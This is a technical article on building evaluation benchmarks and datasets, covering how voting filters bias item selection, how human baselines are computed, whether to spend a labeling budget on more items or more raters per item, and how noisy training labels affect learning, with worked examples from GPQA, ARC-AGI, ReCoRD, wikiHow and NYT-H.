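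In such cases a vote favors the largest group. Suppose an item asks which floor is the first floor. Americans usually mean the one at street level, and Britons the one above it. If 80% of workers are American, the rest are British and everyone follows local custom, all three workers checking an item will agree with the American key 51% of the time and with the British key 0.8% of the time. If equal numbers of items followed each custom, the rule would keep 64 American items for every British one, all by unanimous vote. Adding "in Britain" to the question leaves one right answer, but the builder then needs checkers who know British buildings.

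The same difficulty affects the choice of models to grade other models' work. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a rater could reasonably accept more than one rating. Many tasks still make the rater pick one. The team tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen the usual way, by their agreement with these forced choices, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using ratings in which people could mark every acceptable option.

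### The case for dropping disputed questions

Builders who filter can reasonably reply that a single-answer score means little on an item with two defensible answers. A model that answers "definitely correct" on the parachute pair gets full credit or none, depending on who happened to label the pair. Nie and colleagues found the same problem across their dataset. The models they tested in 2020 were about 90% accurate on the pairs with the most agreement but only about 50% accurate on those with the least, where some did no better than chance. They questioned whether comparing models on the disputed pairs was useful at all.

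They preferred to keep those pairs and score models against the full spread of human answers, which requires many more labels per item. If a benchmark has only one answer key per item, dropping the parachute pair is the right decision.

This argument doesn't justify dropping a hard question that has one right answer, but votes alone can't distinguish such a question from one with two good answers. An item passes 3 of 3 about one time in eight if people split evenly between two good answers, or if half of them make a mistake. People's reactions to the key are more informative. Someone who misread the question will often admit it, while the drummer will still think that "Play Drums" is a good answer for "practice swings". A builder can take a sample of rejected items, show the key to the workers who missed it, and ask whether their own answer is also defensible. If most of the sampled items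 turn out to be sound, the rule is mainly removing hard questions, and the builder should consider a looser one.

### Benchmarks that should be easy for people

Some benchmarks select easy questions on purpose. Kelly and colleagues had people check Humanity's First Exam using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, with no search engine, calculator or AI. The checkers took a median of 1.5 minutes per question.

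The crowd workers were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidate questions and 90.8% on the 136 that reached the final benchmark. Both figures use the same answers that decided the 3-of-4 vote. The vote counts imply that accuracy was already 90.8% on the 251 questions that passed the vote. The later audit removed 115 of these without changing accuracy, so the whole rise came from selecting on the votes. New workers would probably do somewhat worse. They would score about 86% on the 251 under the mix of questions that matched the votes earlier, where people are right 90% of the time on most questions and 50% on the rest.

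Many of the 64 questions that failed the vote may have been sound. The reviewer who read all the answers attributed 244 of the 248 misses to the person who answered, so at most four of the 64 questions had a miss that the reviewer blamed on the question. For example, one question asked about a made-up event, and three of its four checkers answered with the name of a real treaty. Another asked for the capital letters in a sentence, and three of the four checkers listed a letter too many or too few. The reviewer may have been too generous to the questions, given how many faults the later audit found, though some of those faults were in other versions of the questions.

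The rule also affected some subjects more than others. People correctly answered 76% of the mathematical and algorithmic questions and 84% of those about images, while models did best on the mathematical ones and worst on images. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Removing questions that people often get wrong therefore tends to remove ones that models usually get right, which puts models at a disadvantage. Three of the 23 planned types had no questions left after the vote and the audit.

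None of this undermines the benchmark's main result, which is how often models that can solve a group of related questions fail to solve all of them on every try. This gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across 18 models, and from 7.0 to 80.6 when Kelly and colleagues used only the groups whose original question all four people had solved. They also state that the questions are not a uniform sample of what people ask models every day.

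For ARC-AGI-2, the set of colored-grid puzzles, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public in a supervised room. The team paid each participant $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Participants solved 62% of the 13,405 grids they attempted, including many that the team later left out, and 66% of those in the final puzzles. The rate rose only four points partly because a puzzle needed only two successes to pass, and partly because the team moved puzzles that most people solved easily into the training set.

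The paper also reports that at least two people solved every puzzle, which restates the rule, and that people succeeded on 75% of attempts when averaged by puzzle. This average gives every puzzle equal weight, however many people tried it. A puzzle that only two people tried could pass only if both solved it, so such puzzles raise the average. A model that scored 70% would be below people by this average but above them by the other success rate.

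*ARC-AGI-3* similarly reports that people can solve all of its environments, which means that at least two of ten people completed each one. Six or more people completed many of them. The benchmark also compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, which uses only people who finished the level. If four of the ten finished, the baseline is the third-lowest number of actions among those four. An average member of the public might therefore not reach it.

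### Tests that most people should fail

Expert-level tests favor the difficult questions that such a rule tends to remove. GPQA contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be difficult even with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports, in its summary of the human results, that skilled people from other fields were right 34% of the time after an average of more than 30 minutes with free access to the web. Experts in the field reached 65%, and guessing would give 25%. A 3-of-3 rule with non-experts would have kept only about 4% of such questions.

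Researchers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts generally got right and most non-experts got wrong. If the human scores come from the same answers used to select the questions, the selection raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts' score. Suppose three non-experts try each question, and each has a 34% chance of getting any question right. If the builder keeps only the questions that at least two of them missed, their original answers to those questions are right only 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing. New non-experts would still score 34% on the same questions.

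One of GPQA's creators proposed treating the rate of expert agreement as the highest meaningful score. Experts disagreed with the answer key 35% of the time on the questions the team had collected. In a quarter of those cases, they described the mistake they had made. Counting these cases as agreement raises the rate from 65% to about 74%. Up to 26% of the questions could then be faulty, and differences between models that score above 74% on the full set might have little to do with science.

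The ceiling is only approximate. Some experts will have made mistakes without noticing, so fewer than 26% of the questions may be faulty. A model that knew the answer to every sound question and guessed on the rest would score about 80%. Some faults are also predictable, and a model that can work out what the writer meant will earn the point. Scores above the ceiling may therefore partly measure skill at anticipating the writers' mistakes. Diamond has a higher ceiling, because a faulty question could enter it only if the experts agreed with a wrong answer key or wrongly blamed themselves for missing the question.

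Diamond also includes questions that one of the two experts missed, if that expert had made a clear mistake. This saves some hard questions that strict agreement would remove. If experts are right 80% of the time on a hard but sound question and recognize half of their mistakes, a 2-of-2 rule keeps 64% of such questions and the looser rule keeps 80%. Experts who have seen the answer key may accept it too readily, so the builder should ask them to explain where their reasoning failed.

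## More questions or more workers per question

Suppose a builder can pay workers for 6,000 answers to make a test set. The builder could label 6,000 items with one answer each, or 2,000 items by majority vote among three answers each. The majority vote would be right more often than a single answer, and builders have usually chosen it. The better choice depends on whether the builder wants to rank models or measure how accurate each one is.

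*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies how to find the better of two binary classifiers, models that choose between two answers such as "toxic" and "not toxic". It proves that, with a large enough budget, labeling many items once each gives a better chance of picking the right model than labeling fewer items several times and taking a vote. The workers' labels serve as the answer key in that setting, whereas a machine-made item already has an answer key from the program.

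### Why one label each is enough to rank two models

An item affects the gap between two models' scores only if they answer it differently. When they do and the item has only two options, exactly one model matches the label and gets the point. If the label is wrong, the point goes to the model that answered incorrectly.

If one worker is right with probability *q*, the expected gap between the two scores is 2*q* − 1 times the true gap. With workers who are right 90% of the time, a true gap of 2 percentage points shrinks to 1.6 points. A majority of three such workers is right 97.2% of the time, so the gap shrinks only to 1.89 points.

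Voting therefore makes the gap 1.18 times as large. But the builder could have used the same labels to cover three times as many items, and the influence of luck on a score falls with the square root of the number of items. That makes the gap 1.73 times as large relative to luck, which is a bigger gain. More generally, if *M* is the chance that a majority of *m* workers is right, single labels have the advantage when

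√*m* > (2*M* − 1) / (2*q* − 1).

For three workers, the right side equals 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1.5 and so less than √3, about 1.73. For five workers, it stays below 1.88, while √5 is about 2.24. Dorner and Hardt show that the inequality holds for every odd panel larger than one, as long as workers do better than chance. Panels with an even number of workers do worse still because their votes can tie.

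This comparison uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives only an upper limit on the chance of picking the wrong model, so it suggests the result without proving it. The proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives how fast that chance falls as the test set grows. If the better model gains a point on an item with probability *x*, loses one with probability *y* and ties with probability *z*, each extra item multiplies the chance of picking the wrong model by roughly 2√(*xy*) + *z*.

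For two models that are 95% and 93% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, an item with three votes multiplies the chance of failure by 0.99841, and an item with one label multiplies it by 0.99886. The voted item is more informative, but three single-label items cost the same and together multiply the chance of failure by 0.99659.

The advantage of labeling more questions once each grows when a benchmark compares many models. In one of Dorner and Hardt's examples, workers are 75% accurate, the best model is 85% accurate and its rivals are 75% accurate. With one label on each of 1,500 questions, their method guarantees a 95% chance of finding the best of more than 17 models. With three labels on each of 500 questions, the same formula guarantees that chance for only about three models.

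The theorem applies only to large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that it holds for any budget. They compared the two approaches numerically for almost five billion combinations of settings. Under their assumptions, voting never beat the alternative by more than about one part in a trillion, which they attribute to rounding.

### Ranking and absolute accuracy on 6,000 labels

Single labels do much worse at showing how accurate a model is. If a model's true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random, its observed accuracy is

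*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

The first term covers items where the model and the label are both right, and the second covers items where both are wrong, which count as matches because there are only two answers. A model that is truly 95% accurate would score about 86.0% against labels from single workers and 92.5% against majority votes of three workers.

The table shows three ways to use the 6,000 labels. The fourth column is the expected gap, in percentage points, multiplied by the square root of the number of items. The last column is for one model that is 95% accurate and another that is 94% accurate, assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

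| Labels per item | Items | Observed accuracy of a 95% model | Two-point gap: expected gap × √items | Chance of ranking models one point apart correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 86.0% | 124 | 97% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 92.5% | 84 | 90% |
| 5 | 1,200 | 94.2% | 68 | 84% |

Adding questions is therefore more useful for ranking, while adding workers per question is more useful for measuring absolute accuracy. More questions with one label each would make the 86.0% more precise but would not bring it closer to 95%.

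A builder who knew the label error rate *e* exactly could correct the observed accuracy by subtracting *e* and dividing the result by 1 − 2*e*. The single labels would then estimate the model's accuracy to within about 1.1 points, slightly better than the 1.2 points for the votes. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisy test labels are worth one perfect label for this purpose and found that the number can be surprisingly low; it is about four in this example.

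But builders seldom know the label error exactly. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and the workers are 92% accurate, but the builder assumes the workers are 90% accurate. The corrected estimate of the model's accuracy would be 97.3% from single labels and 95.9% from votes of three. A builder who wants to report that a model is 95% accurate should therefore pay for better labels, or at least have experts check enough of them to estimate the error rate.

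This matters most when models are more accurate than the people labeling the data. That has been true in spam filtering since at least 2009, when Cormack and Kołcz noted in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that users' labels contained more errors than the best filters made. A perfect filter would score only 90% against labels that are 90% accurate. It would still tend to rank first if the label errors were random, but a weaker filter that made the same mistakes as the users could score higher than the perfect one.

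### What the theorem assumes

Dorner and Hardt's result depends on several conditions:

- The builder draws items independently, and draws a worker independently for each label.
- On every item, more than half of the workers in the pool would give the right label.
- Labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better model gets right as on those that only the worse model gets right.
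- Differences in difficulty between items don't weaken the majority vote much more on the second group of items than on the first.

The third condition prevents label errors from favoring the worse model. Suppose only the better model is right on 6% of items, and only the worse model is right on 4%. If labels are 75% accurate on the first group and 95% accurate on the second, the expected gap is 0.5 × 6 − 0.9 × 4, or −0.6 points. The worse model is likely to score higher, and adding items makes this more likely. With a majority vote of three workers per item, the expected gap becomes about +0.2 points in favor of the better model.

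This could happen if the worse model had trained on part of the test set and learned its wrong labels. Dorner and Hardt expect the condition to hold in most other cases, since the items a good model misses tend to be hard for people too. Even when they broke the condition in their numerical search, single labels did better in two-thirds of cases.

They also list cases in which the builder may still want several labels per item, such as when a model's exact accuracy matters more than its rank, or when items are expensive. Item cost matters because the theorem includes only the cost of labels. With workers who are 90% accurate, single labels do better than votes of three in the square-root comparison as long as a new item costs less than about four labels, or about 27 cents at the earlier price of 20 cents for three answers. An item made by a program usually costs less than that, but one written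 by a person often doesn't. In WinoGrande, for example, a written sentence cost nearly seven times as much as a check.

The theorem does not cover questions with more than two options, or collecting a third label only when the first two disagree. With 90% accurate workers, collecting labels this way takes an average of 2.18 labels per item and is as accurate as always collecting three. It would raise the figure of 84 in the table to about 99, still well below 124.

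### When the builder wants the spread of opinion

A majority label discards information when people genuinely disagree. If 55% of people call one comment toxic and 95% call another toxic, both get the same label. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) examines how to divide a label budget when the builder may want to keep that difference.

They used a simulator, because hardly any datasets have enough labels per item to test this directly. It worked as follows:

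1. For each item, draw the share of people who would choose each answer, using a distribution fitted to a real dataset.
2. Draw *K* human responses from those shares, and *K* responses from a model A that follows them perfectly.
3. Draw *K* responses from a worse model B, whose shares are partly noise.
4. Score both models against the human responses, and test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce if the two models were equally good.

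The team repeated this for budgets of 100 to 50,000 responses and values of *K* from 1 to 500. The data came from five sets of labels: toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensive content rated in 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about job-related tweets.

One measure, accuracy, compares the model's most common answer with people's most common answer. Another, total variation, adds up the differences between the two sets of shares. The table gives the smallest budget that separated the models when B's shares were 30% noise, and the best number of labels per item at that budget.

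| Data | Accuracy: budget | Labels per item | Total variation: budget | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that the smallest sufficient budget almost always involves more than ten raters per item. This was true for 13 of the 20 combinations of their four measures and the real datasets, including every dataset for total variation but only one for accuracy. Korn and Welty, two members of the team, likewise advise benchmark builders in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) to add items if they care about the majority answer and to add raters if they care about the range of opinion.

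The exception for accuracy was the third jobs question, which has 12 possible answers. In the fitted simulation, the most common answer received about 27% of responses on a typical item, so the question doesn't meet Dorner and Hardt's condition that most workers give the right label.

The large numbers of raters per item cannot be used directly to design a benchmark. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 per item covers only about eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 per item cover a single tweet. So few items were enough in the simulator because model B had the same share of noise on every item. A real model may handle insults well and sarcasm badly, and eight comments would probably be too few to show that. The team acknowledges that it has not tested its recommendations on newly collected data.

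The simulated models also gave only categorical answers, so measuring the spread of a model's answers took many responses. If a model reports probabilities instead, one human label per item can be enough. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic, and one model predicts 60% while another predicts 90%. If the builder scores each prediction by its squared distance from one person's answer (1 for toxic, 0 for not), the expected scores are 0.24 and 0.33. Over many items, the more accurate model would therefore have the lower average error, even with one label each.

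### More evidence on items and raters

For graded ratings, as in *Forest vs Tree*, the best design depends on the measure. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated such ratings and found that as many as 100 per item could help when they measured each model's average distance from the mean human rating. When they counted how often one model came closer than the other, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. A small error in an item's human rating changes the measured distance but seldom changes which model is closer.

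Spreading labels across more items can also help when the goal is to learn about opinion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used a few people's votes to predict those of a larger panel. On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted emotional conversations, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. In all 15 cases of a simulation with fixed budgets, spreading the labels across items did better than concentrating them, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The paper aimed to cover many items, whereas *Forest vs Tree* looked for the smallest sample that could distinguish two models.

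A builder could instead vary the number of raters per item. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more raters to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to those with strong consensus. Its models predicted disagreement from the items alone with moderate success. But they often underestimated it on items where people took opposing sides, so the builder would sometimes miss the items that most needed extra raters.

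For ranking, the evidence from real ratings supports Dorner and Hardt. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators of translated passages. Three translators rated each translation, so the team could simulate many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They then checked how often a second simulated study agreed with all the significant differences from the first.

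Studies with one rating per translation consistently produced more stable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. The raters were experts grading the systems' output, so crowd workers might behave differently. Riley and colleagues warn that a stable ranking can still be wrong. If all the raters preferred literal translations, for example, every study might favor the same system for that reason.

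Stability also depended heavily on how the builder assigned the work. For English–German, it roughly doubled when one translator rated every system's version of a document. Otherwise, a lenient translator might rate more of one system's work than another's. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) similarly notes that if models answer different items, a gap in their scores may only reflect how hard those items were.

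Testing models on the same items is especially useful when the models are similar, because similar models often make the same mistakes. If the models in the example, which are 95% and 94% accurate, made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 10% of items, and 6,000 single labels would rank them correctly 97% of the time. If they disagreed on only 3% of items, the ranking would be correct almost 100% of the time, because there would be fewer items on which either model could beat the other by chance.

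A builder who collects one label per item also needs to avoid relying on a few workers. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, followed raters across items instead of treating every response as independent. In the toxicity data, the same raters labeled all 20 comments in a batch. When the team accounted for these batches, the budget needed to separate two models by accuracy rose from 500 labels to 2,500, though one label per item was still the best design. A harsh rater's habits affect all 20 comments, so the builder learns less from 20 labels by one person than from 20 labels by different people.

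On the other two datasets in that study, however, 40 to 100 labels per item were needed when the measure was accuracy, whereas *Forest vs Tree* had found one or two to be best. The studies differed in how they sampled ratings and how they made one model worse than the other, so it is unclear why their results differ. Both datasets concern safety or offensiveness, on which people often disagree. A builder with that kind of data should not assume that single labels are best just because the final measure is accuracy.

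*AltRA-Test* (2026) similarly finds that testing a language model as a judge requires more items when each item has few annotations or only two possible labels. Its simulations also cover a bias that people and the model share, which it describes as a limitation of any test based on human annotations.

### Removing faulty items is a different job

None of these studies tested having workers remove faulty machine-made items, so what follows is an inference from their assumptions. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item's label is more likely to be right than wrong. When a program supplies the answers, some items have an answer that most workers would reject, and making more items with the same program doesn't reduce the share of such items.

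Voting averages out workers' random slips on a sound item. Removing a faulty item changes which items the test contains. Whether the builder needs to do this before ranking models depends on how the models perform on the faulty items. Suppose the better model leads by *g* points on sound items, the worse model leads by *h* points on faulty ones, and a share *f* of the items are faulty. The expected gap is

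(1 − *f*)*g* − *f* × *h*.

If neither model does better on the faulty items, the gap shrinks only a little, and a large test set still ranks the models correctly. The ranking reverses if *h* is greater than *g*(1 − *f*)/*f*. This could happen if the worse model is closely related to the model that wrote the keys and shares its mistakes.

The next table uses the earlier example, in which 20% of candidates are faulty and workers match the key on 90% of sound items and 40% of faulty ones. It assumes that the check doesn't change the two-point gap on sound items. In the 3-of-3 row, checking stops at an item's first miss to save labels.

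| Check, using 6,000 labels | Items kept | Faulty share | Lead on faulty items that would reverse a two-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All candidates | 20% | 8 points |
| 1 of 1 | 4,800 | 10% | 18 points |
| 3 of 3 | About 1,440 | 2.1% | About 91 points |

If faults favor neither model, the 1-of-1 rule gives the better ranking, because it keeps more than three times as many items. If the worse model has a 20-point lead on faulty items, the 1-of-1 rule tends to rank the models in the wrong order, no matter how many items the builder adds, while the 3-of-3 rule still favors the better model by about 1.5 points.

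The best use of the labels also depends on the kind of fault. If all the faulty items had wrong keys that only 5% of workers accept, one worker per item would leave 1.4% of the kept items faulty, and the builder could spend the rest of the budget on more items. If all the faulty items were like "practice swings", where 70% of workers give the key, about 16% of the kept items would still be faulty after one worker and 11% after a 3-of-3 check. Such an item satisfies the theorem's condition, since most workers agree with the key, but a model can still lose credit for a good answer. For such items, asking workers to mark every acceptable option would help more than asking more people the same question.

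Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels per item on a small sample before labeling the full test set, to find unclear instructions and items that most workers would label incorrectly. A benchmark builder who can collect 6,000 labels could use the first 1,000 to get five answers to each of 200 candidate questions. An expert could then sort the questions workers disagreed on by type of fault and check a sample of the rest.

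## Building a large unchecked training set and a small checked test set

In wikiHow goal-step inference, the source of the "practice swings" item, workers checked only the test items. In ReCoRD, the set of fill-in-the-blank news questions, one worker checked each training item and two checked each test item.

### wikiHow goal-step inference

Zhang and colleagues made three tasks from 112,505 wikiHow articles. In goal inference, the model receives a step and picks which of four goals the step serves. In step inference, it receives a goal and picks the step that helps achieve it. In step ordering, it receives a goal and two steps and picks the step that comes first.

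The program made a step inference item in four stages:

1. Take a step from an article as the key and the article's title as the goal.
2. Compare steps by the average embedding of their verbs, and use the three most similar steps from other wikiHow categories as distractors.
3. Choose one of the four steps at random as the new key, and replace the goal with the title of that step's article.
4. Drop the item if a filter flags it, for example because a step is as uninformative as "Serve!" or because a distractor closely resembles one of the goal's own steps.

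Without the third stage, the other three options would all resemble the correct answer, so a model could pick it out without reading the goal. The last filter checks for a second correct answer. Goal inference had a similar filter, but it apparently missed "practice swings."

The step-ordering task needed an extra filter because many articles list alternatives rather than a sequence. Three annotators marked 1,000 articles as ordered or unordered, and the team trained a model on their labels to classify the rest. The model's "ordered" labels were correct 88% of the time in cross-validation and every time in a further test on 40 articles. If 88% is the better estimate, about one in eight of the articles used has no real order, so its answer keys are arbitrary.

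The team then drew random samples of 4,800, 4,800 and 9,300 items and checked them under the 3-of-3 rule to get the test splits. Finally, it deleted every remaining item that shared a goal or step with a test item and used the rest for training.

| Task | 3 workers gave the key (test split) | 2 workers | 1 worker | None | Training split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step inference | 2,250 | 1,031 | 556 | 307 | 374,278 |
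| Goal inference | 1,703 | 1,122 | 813 | 534 | 185,231 |
| Step ordering | 3,100 | 2,732 | 1,854 | 1,014 | 836,128 |

Workers earned 83 cents for every 15 multiple-choice items or 30 ordering items, so the whole check cost about $2,370 before the platform's fee. Checking the three training splits at the same rates would have cost about $162,000.

The instructions told workers to choose one option even if several seemed equally likely. Workers could answer that none was likely, but a worker who thought of both golf and drums had no way to report that.

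### ReCoRD

In ReCoRD, a passage consists of the opening paragraphs of a CNN or Daily Mail article and the editors' bullet points. The question is a later sentence from the same article with a name blanked out, and the reader picks the missing name from those in the passage, about 18 on average. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *ReCoRD*, describe how they built it:

1. A program made 770,000 questions from 170,000 articles.
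2. The team trained a reading model on four-fifths of the questions and had it answer the remaining fifth, rotating until it had answered them all. They dropped the 68% it got right, which left 244,000.
3. One worker answered each of these questions, and gave the key on 122,000.
4. About 100,000 of the 122,000 became the training split.
5. A second worker answered the other 22,000 and gave the key on about 20,000, which the team divided equally between the development and test splits.

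Each training question therefore had to pass one worker's check (a 1-of-1 rule), and each test question had to pass two (a 2-of-2 rule). Workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each question. At 30 seconds per question, the first check would have cost about $7,300 and the second about $660, because the second covered far fewer questions, most of which were sound.

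### Estimating the pool from the pass rates

The two pass rates give a rough estimate of what share of candidates were sound. The estimate assumes that workers never give the key on a faulty item. Every item that passes the first check is then sound, so the second pass rate is *p*, the chance that a worker gives the key on a sound item. This makes *p* 20,000 / 22,000, or about 0.91. The first pass rate is *v* × *p*, where *v* is the share of sound items, so *v* is 0.50 / 0.91, or about 0.55.

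On this estimate, about 110,000 of the 244,000 questions (45%) were faulty. The machine filter had raised the proportion of faulty questions. If the reading model answered every faulty question incorrectly, those 110,000 made up only 14% of the original 770,000.

The estimate also predicts that a third worker's answer would match the key on 91% of the finished items. ReCoRD collected a third answer for its human baseline, and 91.3% of these answers matched the key on the test split.

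Some faulty items still passed the check. When the team read 100 items from the development split, 6 were ambiguous. In one passage, the head of Wesfarmers, an Australian company, suggests that its rival Aldi may not be paying its fair share of tax. The question asks which company paid almost 31% on average, but the answer isn't clear from the passage.

The pool therefore needs a third class, ambiguous items on which workers sometimes give the key. Let *s* be the share of sound items, *a* the share of ambiguous ones, and *r* the chance that a worker gives the key on an ambiguous one. The remaining items never pass. Then

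*sp* + *ar* = 0.50 (first check)

*sp*² + *ar*² = 0.50 × 0.91 = 0.455 (both checks)

*ar*² / 0.455 = 0.06 (ambiguous share of the finished items).

There are four unknowns and three equations, so one value has to be a guess. If *r* is 0.5, as it would be with two equally good answers, 46% of the pool was sound, 11% was ambiguous and 43% never passed, and *p* rises to 0.96. The training split, which had only one check, would be about 11% ambiguous. That figure is based on six items, so it could easily be as low as 4% or as high as 23%.

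The wikiHow counts support the need for a third class. If workers never chose the keyed answer on faulty items, the ratio of items with three matches to items with two would imply that *p* is 0.87 for step inference. About 160 items would then have exactly one match, but 556 had one.

If each item has three answers, a builder can also estimate *r* by finding the two groups of items that would reproduce all four counts.

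| Task | Share of items in the upper group | Workers giving the key, upper group | Workers giving the key, lower group | Lower-group share of the test split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step inference | 75% | 89% | 34% | 1.7% |
| Goal inference | 63% | 86% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Step ordering | 65% | 81% | 32% | 3.2% |

Two groups can fit these counts exactly whether or not the pool has two kinds of item. The lower group will include hard items as well as faulty ones. An item like "practice swings", on which most workers give the key, would mostly count toward the upper group. The last column is therefore only a rough guide to the residual error rate.

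The workers saw random samples of the pool, so the table's figures also apply to the unchecked training splits. Most people would disagree with the key on between a quarter and 37% of the training items. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, still scored between 82% and 88% on the three test splits after training on this data.

### Why training data can be noisier

Suppose each label has two possible values and a share *h* of the training labels is wrong at random. Training amounts to choosing the rule that best fits the labels. As with noisy test labels, random errors shrink the expected gap between a better rule and a worse one to 1 − 2*h* times its true size, but the better rule is still expected to fit the labels better.

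Because the influence of luck falls only with the square root of the number of examples, a learner needs 1 / (1 − 2*h*)² times as many examples to detect the smaller gap. So *n* noisy examples are worth roughly

*n*(1 − 2*h*)²

clean ones. The same factor appears in a theorem by Angluin and Laird from the 1980s, which Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves in full. If one of *H* possible rules is exactly right, then

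2 ln(2*H*/*δ*) / (*ε*²(1 − 2*h*)²)

examples are enough to find a rule with a true error below *ε*, except with probability *δ*. The theorem gives a number that is always sufficient, and real learners may need fewer, so the formula for *n* is a rule of thumb.

| Labels wrong at random | Value of a noisy example | Noisy examples worth 100,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 123,000 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 156,000 |
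| 20% | 0.36 | 278,000 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 625,000 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 2,500,000 |

With four options and wrong keys spread evenly over the three incorrect options, the shrinking factor is 1 − 4*h*/3, so the loss is smaller. At 20% noise, an example would be worth about 0.54 times as much as a clean one.

A training set of 300,000 two-option items with 20% of the keys wrong at random is about as useful as 108,000 clean items. Checking them all under a 3-of-3 rule, with workers who give the key on 90% of sound items and 40% of faulty ones, would leave about 179,000 items with 2.1% of the keys wrong, which are about as useful as 164,000 clean ones. At 20 cents per item for three answers, that costs $60,000. The builder could get the same benefit by generating another 155,000 unchecked items, which costs almost nothing if the source has enough material. Some sources don't have enough. The wikiHow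 program, for example, had already tried to make an item from every step on the site.

*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares two baseline methods for labeling training data. One labels each example once, and the other takes votes on each example until nearly every label is right. Voting needs only slightly more labels in total.

Adding more items does not help a test split in this way. In the 6,000-label example, the model scored 86% when its true accuracy was 95%, and more items would have made that score more precise but no closer to 95%.

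Researchers can also reuse a checked test split to evaluate later models. The goal inference check cost about $800, or $16 per model if researchers test 50 models on it. Training splits can be reused too, but researchers now test many models without training them on the accompanying training split, so only the test items affect those models' scores.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula assumes that errors fall at random. Diochnos describes two adversaries that show how much this matters. The first gets a random share *h* of the labels and may flip any of them, but the learner needs no more examples than if all of those labels were flipped. The second chooses which labels to change, and can raise the trained model's error to *ε* by changing a fraction slightly larger than *ε*/2.

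A program that makes mistakes on one kind of item can have the same effect as the second adversary. Suppose a tenth of all items concern pairs of similar activities, and the program's key is wrong on just over half of those, or about 5% of all items. If these errors were spread randomly across all items, the data would keep about 80% of its value. But a model that treats all the items in this group alike will learn the wrong answer for the whole group and get 10% of all items wrong, even if the program produces more training items.

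*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of claims about US Supreme Court decisions. A language model wrote the claims, and a second model from another developer removed those that the case summaries did not support. Each claim is labelled supported, refuted, or overruled, which means that a later decision overturned the one it relies on. Two people checked 638 claims and selected 574 as clear and factual, and 500 of these became the test split. The 5,794 training claims had only the machine checks.

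The two people accepted 530 of the 579 supported and refuted claims but only 44 of the 59 overruled ones. If they had rejected training claims at the same rates, overruled claims, which make up 8% of the training split, would have accounted for about 20% of the rejections. Fifty-nine is a small sample, but it suggests that the 457 overruled training claims are the ones to check first, which would take much less work than checking the whole split.

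### Distant supervision and NYT-H

*Distant supervision* labels sentences automatically using facts from a database. If the database lists Steve Jobs as a founder of Apple, every sentence that mentions both names is labeled as stating that Jobs founded Apple, even "Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985." Researchers use these labels to train systems for relation extraction, which means finding such facts in text. For years the main dataset was NYT10, which combined New York Times articles with a database called Freebase. Its training and test labels were both automatic.

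Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation*, rebuilt it as NYT-H. They kept automatic labels on 107,093 training sentences and had people check 9,955 test sentences. Two annotators judged whether each test sentence stated the relation the program had assigned, and a third decided when they disagreed. The two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75. The annotators confirmed only 5,202 of the labels, or 52%.

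The error rate varied widely by type of label. People confirmed 79% of the labels for a person working for a company, but only 8% of those for a city being a country's capital. Most sentences that mention Paris and France don't state that Paris is the capital. The training split has 7,340 sentences with the capital label. If the same 8% applies there, more than 6,700 are wrong, and a model can fit nearly all of them from the two names alone.

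The team scored eight neural networks, all from before 2020, against both sets of test labels. The table gives each system's average F1 over 21 relations, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first four systems classify single sentences, and the last four classify all the sentences about a pair of names together.

| System | Automatic test labels | Human test labels |
|---|---|---|
| CR-CNN | 61.0 | 45.1 |
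| ATT-BLSTM | 60.2 | 45.9 |
| PCNN | 57.7 | 44.0 |
| CNN | 54.7 | 39.0 |
| CNN+ONE | 45.3 | 39.5 |
| PCNN+ONE | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| PCNN+ATT | 34.9 | 28.8 |
| CNN+ATT | 31.7 | 26.4 |

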